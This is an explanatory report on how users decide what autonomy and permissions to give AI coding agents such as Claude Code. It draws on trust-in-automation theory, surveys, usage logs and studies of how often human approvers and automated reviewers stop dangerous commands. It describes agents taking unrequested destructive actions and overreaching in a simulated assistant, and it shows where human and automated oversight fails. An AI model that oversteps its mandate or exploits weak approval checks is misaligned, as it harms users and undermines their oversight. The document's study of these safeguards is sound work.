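# User trust or measured reliability: on what grounds should AI agents be given autonomy and permissions?

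## What does a user grant an AI agent, and on what grounds?

An AI agent is a language model with tools through which it acts, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to act on, an agent can run commands, send messages or spend money itself, so its user has to decide how much it may do unchecked. Agents are already common among software developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

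A user can decide what to grant an AI agent based on a feeling that it will do well, its record in tests, or the harm a mistake would cause. How much weight each deserves is an open question, and older research on autopilots and factory controllers is relevant to it.

### One task, from request to result

In an example from *Loop engineering*, a guide by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, a user asks for a like button. Claude Code reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the work back for checking. Each file read, edit and test run is a tool call, a single action the agent takes through a tool. The model itself only produces text, some of which is a request in a fixed format to open a file or run a command. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then requests another call or gives its final answer.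 Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a whole session as repetitions of this cycle.

Now suppose the site also has to record who pressed the button, so its database needs a new column. The agent searches the project, edits a few files and runs the tests. It then has two calls left to make. One applies a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, to the site's live database. The migration adds the new column and deletes an old one. The other call pushes the new code to the repository the developer shares with colleagues.

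What the agent can do depends on what the developer has granted. The permission scope is the set of resources and kinds of action available to the agent. Here it includes the project folder, the command line, perhaps the network, and also the database if its password is in a file the agent can read. The approval mode determines which tool calls need the user's consent. In a strict mode, the agent shows the developer each command and waits for approval before running it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an action can affect. If the same migration runs in a sandbox that holds only a copy of the database, it can damage only the copy.

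Checking the finished code does not replace these controls. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews. But checking every action can mean frequent interruptions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, estimate that one request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service. They examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set the scope, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let users write rules in advance.

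### Approval modes

Claude Code offers six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out roughly as follows.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| acceptEdits | Reading, file edits and common file commands inside the working folder | Code that the user reviews afterwards |
| plan | Reading and, where available, commands that an automated reviewer passes; edits wait until the user approves a plan | Exploring a project before changing it |
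| auto | Reading and edits in the working folder; most other actions if an automated reviewer passes them | Long tasks |
| dontAsk | Pre-approved tools and read-only commands; the program refuses everything else | Scripts that run unattended |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything, with no reviewer | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

The automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks tool calls for the user. In Manual mode, the developer adding the like button would have to approve the edits, the test run, the migration and the push. In acceptEdits mode, the edits go through without a prompt, but the other calls still need approval. In Auto mode, the edits and usually the push go ahead, but the reviewer blocks migrations on live systems by default. In bypassPermissions mode, all of these calls run without approval.

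Even there, Claude Code prompts before a command that would delete the user's whole home folder, and a rule the user has written to forbid an action applies in every mode.

Many users never pick a mode. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, a new session in a terminal or in the VS Code editor normally starts in auto; on Enterprise plans and with API keys, it starts in Manual. Wang and colleagues had found that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. By default, auto mode goes a good way towards relying on a model alone, although the user can still add rules that force a prompt.

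### Autonomy and permission

Two of the modes in the table, dontAsk and bypassPermissions, never stop for routine consent. An agent in dontAsk can do only what someone listed beforehand, while an agent in bypassPermissions can do nearly anything the machine allows. An agent's autonomy (how long and how freely it acts) is therefore separate from its permission (what it can reach).

Anthropic and OpenAI both build their products around this split. According to Anthropic, the modes decide whether Claude Code asks before an action, while the sandbox and other isolation decide what the action can access once it runs. OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex, its coding agent. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

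Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar but more general distinction between autonomy and agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator but works through sums all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. Neither property follows from skill. A capable agent may be told to consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one may run freely on a simple, well-defined job.

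Autonomy and permissions are separate, so a user can grant more of one while limiting the other, for instance by letting an agent act freely inside a container that holds nothing of value. This works less well when an approval prompt is the only limit on an agent with broad permissions. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that needs a single click of approval to do so carry similar risks.

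### Five roles for the user

The same authors define five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. They vary only the level, keeping the model, its tools and the request the same. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on demand or completes a line of code. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. For example, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly and keeps the data analysis. With the user as *consultant*, the agent leads and asks questions such as which literature to pursue further. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but may not be able to take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets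 an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a login page, or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* reads the activity log and has only one control, an emergency off-switch.

Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents that organisations build for themselves, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. It adopts the five roles unchanged and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

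The five roles only loosely match actual products. A developer in Manual mode repeatedly approves actions, but Feng and colleagues rate an agent that must consult its user before each action as low in autonomy, well below the approver level. Plan mode resembles consultation, except that the user can also edit the plan, as a collaborator would. Even bypassPermissions falls short of the observer level, because the user can switch modes mid-session. When Wu and colleagues tried the five roles as answer options in a survey pilot, participants found them slow and difficult to interpret, and the team replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The roles are probably more useful to people designing agents than to users describing how they work with one.

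Feng and colleagues also leave a problem open at the approver level. The agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need the user's approval, and the user has to read the request before approving it.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

A role or mode describes what the user has granted an agent. Long before coding agents existed, automation researchers studied why people grant too much or too little autonomy. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automated systems. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it.

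In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See trace misuse and disuse partly to a mismatch between what people feel about a machine and what it can do. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm, and they treat reliance as behaviour. They link the two using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. For example, an operator may trust a system but still work by hand because there is no time to engage it. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. A developer who has never changed a coding agent's default settings relies on auto mode whether or not they trust it.

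*Felt trust* is the user's expectation that the agent will do well, however that expectation arose. *Reliance* is what the user actually lets the agent do. *Evaluated reliability* is a measure of how often an agent succeeds, and how consistently and safely it performs, on defined tasks under stated conditions. It is a fallible estimate of what Lee and See call the capability of the automation.

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a system's capability. Calibration is the match between the two. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity describes what the trust applies to. A user with high functional specificity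 trusts an agent to write tests but distrusts it with databases, while a user with low specificity has a single opinion of the whole agent. Specificity also applies over time, because a system that performs well today may perform badly when conditions change.

Their examples of failure include both relying on automation too much and using it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

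The same kind of aid can produce both too much reliance and too little. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) compared experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a soldier was hiding in the picture. In one experiment, an automated detector gave its verdict first. Participants erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so they wrongly followed it more often than they wrongly ignored it. This held whether the detector was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. In the other experiments, students saw the verdict only after committing to their own answer. They then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons, and 81% of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate still chose their own. The comparison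 runs across separate studies with slightly different tasks, and Dzindolet and colleagues call it indirect evidence, but people's reliance did not follow the accuracy figures available to them in either setting.

Felt trust and measurement are compatible. Lee and See name three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A user who reads an agent's test results and therefore expects good work has felt trust based on evaluated reliability. Felt trust can also rest on reputation or gossip, which Lee and See list among the influences on people who have no direct experience yet.

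### Three grounds for a grant

The remaining candidate ground, *stakes*, concerns the action more than the agent. An action's stakes are the harm that follows if it is wrong, including how many people the harm reaches and whether anyone can undo it.

The like button example shows how felt trust, evaluated reliability and stakes can diverge. Suppose the developer has worked with the agent for a month and is pleased with it. Her company has also tested it. In these invented results, the agent gets page layouts right on the first attempt in 70 of 100 trials and database migrations in 96 of 100. Two tool calls are waiting. One restyles the button in a file that a single command can restore. The other runs the migration, which deletes an old column of customer records that nobody has backed up.

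If permission depends on her felt trust, both calls run, because her good opinion covers the agent as a whole. If it depends on evaluated reliability, and the company requires 90 successes in 100, the migration runs because the agent meets that bar on migrations, while the restyling falls short and waits for her approval. If it depends on the stakes, the restyling runs because a botched layout takes a minute to fix, and the migration waits because its worst outcome is permanent.

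The grounds also change for different reasons. If the developer moves the migration to a sandbox with a copy of the data, the stakes fall sharply, but the test record and her opinion of the agent stay the same. If a colleague who lost a day's work to the agent last week takes over from her, only the felt trust changes. A new version of the model puts the test record in doubt, but the developer may well go on trusting the agent as before. The grounds also differ in what is needed before someone can use them to decide. A success rate can't justify a permission until someone sets a minimum, and stakes require a judgement about which harms are serious, but a user who relies on felt trust can decide immediately.

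Products already mix different grounds for granting autonomy. In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer sorts actions by stakes. It blocks by default the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and allows ordinary edits in the working folder. Anthropic also advises people to use the mode for tasks where they "trust the general direction", and not in place of review on sensitive operations.

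## What do users' permission choices depend on?

Anthropic advises users to use auto mode where they trust the general direction, which leaves the judgement to them. Evidence on how users decide comes from logs and settings files, which record what they do, and from surveys, in which they describe what they do or would accept. Survey respondents mostly mention risk and scope, but the logs and settings suggest that experience, habit and defaults also matter a good deal.

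### Experience with the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the largest body of logs, covering millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic sells the product it studied, and outsiders cannot check the raw data. Among users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, with no manual approval of any tool call. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

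Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase in interruptions as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

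Both descriptions fit, because the interruption rate nearly doubled, yet experienced users still let about ten in eleven turns run to the end. Not every interruption is a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approve reflects accumulating trust, but the logs show how much users rely on the agent, not whether they trust it, and the rise could have other causes. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so some users may only later have found the mode they would have preferred from the start. People who dislike or distrust an agent also probably give up long before their 750th session, so the average rate of auto-approve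 could rise even if nobody changed their habits.

The logs also suggest that autonomy depends on more than the model's capability. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases. If capability alone limited the longest turns, their length should have jumped with each release, because a better model reaches users on a particular day. Something that changes gradually must therefore have contributed, and Anthropic proposes growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to the product.

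The curve's smoothness is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and it is weaker evidence against capability than it first appears. The published curve is a seven-day rolling average, which blurs sudden changes, and a jump would blur further if users took weeks to move to a new model. Better models can also finish the same work faster, which shortens turns. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the user base was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Who uses the product, and for what, probably affects turn length as much as users' opinions of the agent do.

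Anthropic also found less human involvement when agents worked on harder tasks. Among tool calls by agents that other companies run, 87% of those on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds. If people supervised agents most closely on the tasks where the agents were most likely to fail, the pattern would presumably be reversed.

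Anthropic's two explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Under the first explanation, users can become less involved without trusting the agent more. Complex tasks also aren't necessarily high-stakes. A compiler is hard to write, but a faulty one on a test machine harms nobody, while a one-line edit can take down a live website. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so users were probably mostly giving agents freedom to take actions that someone could undo.

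### Differences between developers and between tasks

Logs don't show why one user gives agents more autonomy than another does. Wu and colleagues studied this by asking 203 developers how much autonomy they give agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, as did 51% for documentation, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. But answers for every activity ranged from 1 to 5. For example, 12% closely supervised agents in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning.

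Wu and colleagues modelled each rating as the overall average, plus an adjustment for how far the developer's ratings tend to be above or below that average, a similar adjustment for the activity, and a remainder. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 32.7%) and differences between activities for 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%). The remainder accounted for the other 70.3%.

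The developer therefore predicts the rating better than the activity does. The task may still matter considerably, because the 2.1% includes only differences between activities that hold across developers. For example, one developer might let the agent work freely on documentation and watch it closely on tests, while her colleague does the reverse. Both adjust to the task, but their differences cancel out in the averages, so this variation ends up in the model's remainder, along with measurement error and the effects of factors the survey did not measure.

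The 2.1% is even weaker evidence about stakes. "Testing" can mean trying out a throwaway script or checking the software of a medical device, and a developer who distinguishes sharply between the two can give only one rating. The 27.6% can't be read as a measure of how much developers trust agents, because they also differ in the agents they use, their employers' rules, whether they work in a sandbox and how readily they give high ratings. Product design may also affect these figures. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it laborious to vary them by kind of work.

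In *You Shall Not Pass!*, a study at Microsoft, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then sorted the 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale of AI autonomy, and two researchers who recoded a sample largely agreed with them. The median answer was the middle level, at which AI does the work but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. About 74% of answers were at or below that level, 10% let AI go ahead unless the developer vetoed it, and 16% accepted full automation.

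Here, the type of task clearly affected how much AI autonomy developers accepted. Compared with development work such as coding, the odds of accepting a higher level were about a third as large for mentoring, communication and similar work, and 1.67 times as large for testing, code review and security. One participant did not let AI lead design work because a misunderstanding there could derail a whole project. Other reasons had nothing to do with harm or reliability. Developers who identified more with a task and enjoyed it more accepted less autonomy, and one did not want to hand over the coding he liked doing.

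Even so, all the factors Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including task type, experience with AI and tolerance for risk, explained only 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding a personal baseline for each developer to the model raised the figure to 49%. Most of what the model explained therefore came from lasting differences between developers that the measured traits didn't capture. Felt trust might be part of those differences, but the study can't show whether it is, because the researchers deliberately asked whether AI *should* do a task, not whether developers think it *can*.

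### What people say they weigh

People's answers sound much more like a policy when they are asked about a single permission request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. The table shows some of their answers.

| Condition or request | Stated effect on willingness | Share of respondents |
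|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly bounded scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Trust in the tool or vendor, from experience or reputation | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Safeguards that constrain risky actions | More likely to grant | 55.1% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
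| Action that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Most of these rows concern the action and its context, and together they give a rough judgement of how much is at stake. Reversibility came up in the interviews. One interviewee's agent had once asked to delete the entire C drive. He asks the agent why it wants to delete something, prefers to do the deletion himself if it is justified, and keeps backups to recover from mistakes.

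Trust ranks lower in the table, though more than half the respondents selected it. The survey's wording combines trust based on experience with an agent and trust in its vendor. Someone who has watched an agent do good work for months has some evidence about it, while someone who relies on the vendor's name has much less. Respondents could tick as many statements as they liked from a list that the researchers had built from the interviews. The percentages therefore show how many people recognise each consideration, but not which one a person who ticked both "bounded scope" and "trust" would put first when the two conflict.

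The same respondents described habits that fit poorly with following a policy. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. Another 20.6% approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another said that when he has three hours to deliver something, he reads nothing, tests the result and ships it if it works.

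### How stated and actual practice fit together

Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. People seem to take more care when the stakes are higher, but the gap is modest for people who hold firm views about sensitive data.

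Developers who had heard about problems with agents reported reviewing agents' actions less closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The odds were still 2.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78) after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear more stories and also approve more. The 65 developers who worked on systems where failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

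One reading is that informed developers rely less on prompts and more on watching the agent work, as 57% of the whole sample said they do. That would match the rise in interruptions in Anthropic's logs. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who granted more autonomy made up for it elsewhere. These developers tended to scrutinise prompts less, and they did not make greater use of any safeguard in the survey. The survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, so it can't show whether knowing of an incident changed anyone's behaviour.

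Settings files record users' permission choices without relying on their memory. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. In the same count, 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is barely narrower than the first, since a Python program can itself delete files, send data or launch other commands. At some point, 62% of users had turned on bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions.

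Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing manual approval with its automated reviewer, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look bad. The figures also don't show where the sessions ran. A developer who turns off all checks inside a container that holds nothing of value is doing what 82.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents describe, granting more because the environment is isolated. Nobody has published the share of sessions with all checks off that ran in isolation, so the 25% could reflect sensible use of sandboxes, recklessness, or both.

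The interpreter rules are harder to explain as a weighing of risk and scope. Someone who allows all Python commands has probably grown tired of approving test runs, and may not realise that a rule they chose with one familiar, low-risk command in mind permits almost anything. People can hold sincere views about stakes and still end up with settings that don't reflect them, because they choose once, in the middle of a task, and the choice applies to everything that follows.

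*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested experimentally whether it helps to have people set their rules in advance, away from the pressure of a task. Salerno and colleagues report that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to the moment of the prompt, when repetition and deadlines have the most influence. They conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a tool that learns a user's preferences from past approvals may keep granting permissions the user never really considered.

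Defaults also make permission choices harder to interpret. Users in the February study had to switch approvals off themselves, because Anthropic began making auto mode the default only on 14 August 2026. If usage figures from after that date show a large rise in autonomy among beginners, the rise will be weak evidence of trust.

Users' trust in an agent can itself depend on how the product divides control between them and the agent. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 people each used an agent that wrote group chat messages for them. One version asked for approval of every message, another sent every message without asking, and a third asked only when it detected possibly sensitive information. Participants trusted the third version more than the one that always asked,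 and felt more in control of it, although it gave them fewer chances to intervene. Trust in the fully autonomous version did not differ significantly from trust in the one that always asked.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the way control was arranged must have caused the difference in trust. The usual account, in which trust grows first and permission follows, is therefore incomplete. The experiment was short and used simulated chat partners, so it provides little evidence about how trust develops over months of real work.

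### Do users grant too little?

Anthropic also concludes from its logs that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang." The Decoder notes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI make similar arguments. All three companies earn more when people use AI more, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that giving the agent more freedom did not lead to worse work among these users. It doesn't show that they had previously given the agent less freedom than it could handle. The models and the product both improved over those months, so the agent may have needed fewer corrections because it made fewer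 mistakes. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users of the company's product.

Comparing test results with the length of turns in Claude Code can't establish whether users give the agent less autonomy than it can handle, or how much less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are "not directly comparable", because the first measures human working time and the second measures the agent's running time. If an agent finishes in half an hour what would take a person five hours, a 42-minute turn may contain more than five hours of human work.

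METR's setting also had no human interaction and no real consequences. A 50% success rate is a strange standard for what a model can "handle", because half of the attempts fail. That may be acceptable for a draft that someone will check, but not for a change to a live database.

Turn length is also a poor measure of whether users are too strict, because it depends on the task and on how often the agent stops to ask questions, which Claude Code does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Someone who runs in bypassPermissions and requests a one-line fix has granted almost every permission, yet appears in the logs as a turn of a few seconds. Short turns are therefore evidence about autonomy, but provide almost no evidence about permissions. The June settings suggest that permissions are often very wide. Many users may be giving agents less work to do alone than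 the agents could manage, but more access than that work requires.

Developers who hold back autonomy have reasons besides doubts about the agent's ability. Wu and colleagues asked what would make their respondents grant more autonomy, and 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned more reliable work. But 59% mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, limiting what it can reach, or being able to undo its mistakes. One respondent would happily give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". A more capable model would meet only part of that condition, and the rest depends on the software around it.

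## How well do people judge the actions they are asked to approve?

Manual approval protects a user only if the user refuses harmful requests. Two rates measure how well a reviewer, human or automated, does this: the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses. A user who refuses every request has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every harmless action, so neither rate means much without the other. Product logs normally contain neither rate because they record users' answers but not which requests were harmful.

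### Approval rates

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the August post in which Anthropic made auto mode the default. Anthropic takes these figures as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to answer many prompts. It accepts that most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

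Careful review would also produce a high approval rate if harmful requests are rare. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, users refuse a share *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f* of all requests. In Claude Code, this share is 3%. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A user who stops every harmful request, and refuses 2% of the harmless ones because she wants the work done differently, refuses about 3% overall. So does a user who never stops a harmful request and refuses 3% of the harmless ones. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether users catch harmful requests.

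Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so people do not simply accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan gives a user much more to disagree with than a command does. It may be too ambitious or leave out something she cares about, whereas a request to run the tests is hard to object to. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to look at one before work starts, so they are probably more willing to read it closely.

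The rise from 93% to 97% in those five months may have causes other than growing carelessness. Users who moved to auto mode stopped answering most prompts, and those who stayed with manual approval may differ from them. Newer models may also request fewer actions that should be refused.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester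 approved it.

Testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the reviewer both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
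|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column suggests that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the automated reviewer. Requiring a tester's approval for everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

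Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. This decline is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than any approval rate, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Part of the decline may also come from differences between testers. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so unless the vendor timed the planted prompt at random, careless testers may have received a disproportionate share of the late ones.

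With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way. Apart from Anthropic's commercial interest in the result, the more serious doubts are about the design, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they grant more in a controlled environment, so a tester who approved a destructive command in a throwaway workspace may have been indifferent to the result rather than inattentive. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made testers more careful, but having nothing at risk probably mattered more. The 13.6% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate for developers guarding their own files, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

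Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that about one person in seven reads every prompt and would have caught any such command, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an employer could identify the careful reviewers and rely on their approval, but in the second, anyone's approval would offer little protection. Anthropic had allowed for careful reviewers in March, when it wrote in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that for people who check every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

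Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so the study can't show how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. The planted command was probably also relatively easy for the automated reviewer to catch, because the reviewer's most common known mistake is treating a risky action as one the user has consented to, and presumably no tester had said anything that could pass for consent to this one.

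The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not lead to safe behaviour. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would have passed the automated reviewer. He would like more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection that Anthropic makes in the same post. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

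### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in actual use, where developers do have something to lose. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for a fully reversible change in the local workspace, 7 for something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible, company-wide damage. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm that users had requested.

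Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, so the difference could arise from the flagging alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 sessions in each mode include 60 with serious unintended harm, and the safety systems flag all of those. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,500 auto sessions, the shares are 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The real systems may have flagged both modes in the same way, but ruling out this problem would require the flagging rate for each mode, which Anthropic does not report.

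The users also chose their own modes. If they follow Anthropic's advice to keep manual approval for sensitive work, their manual sessions will involve live databases more often, and a mistake on a live database can reach severity 7. On the other hand, auto sessions probably contain more actions each, so they have more chances to go wrong, which makes their lower rate more impressive.

If the model that graded the sessions shares blind spots with the model that reviews actions in auto mode, it will miss the same harms that the reviewer let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have involved no human judgement, because any rules that users had written to let shell commands run without a prompt apply in full in those sessions. The comparison suggests that manual approval, as developers set it up in practice, offers weak protection. It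 is weaker evidence of how well developers judge the prompts they do see.

### Everyday requests in plain language

Human reviewers did better in a much smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach: they went beyond what the user had asked for. Every participant saw the same plain-language description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

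Participants worked under one of three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, 44 people had an automated reviewer, which let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant. In the third, 35 people first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

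People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with the automated reviewer and 39.6% for those with standing rules. After Yan adjusted for the action and the order of presentation, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after she corrected for multiple comparisons. She added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

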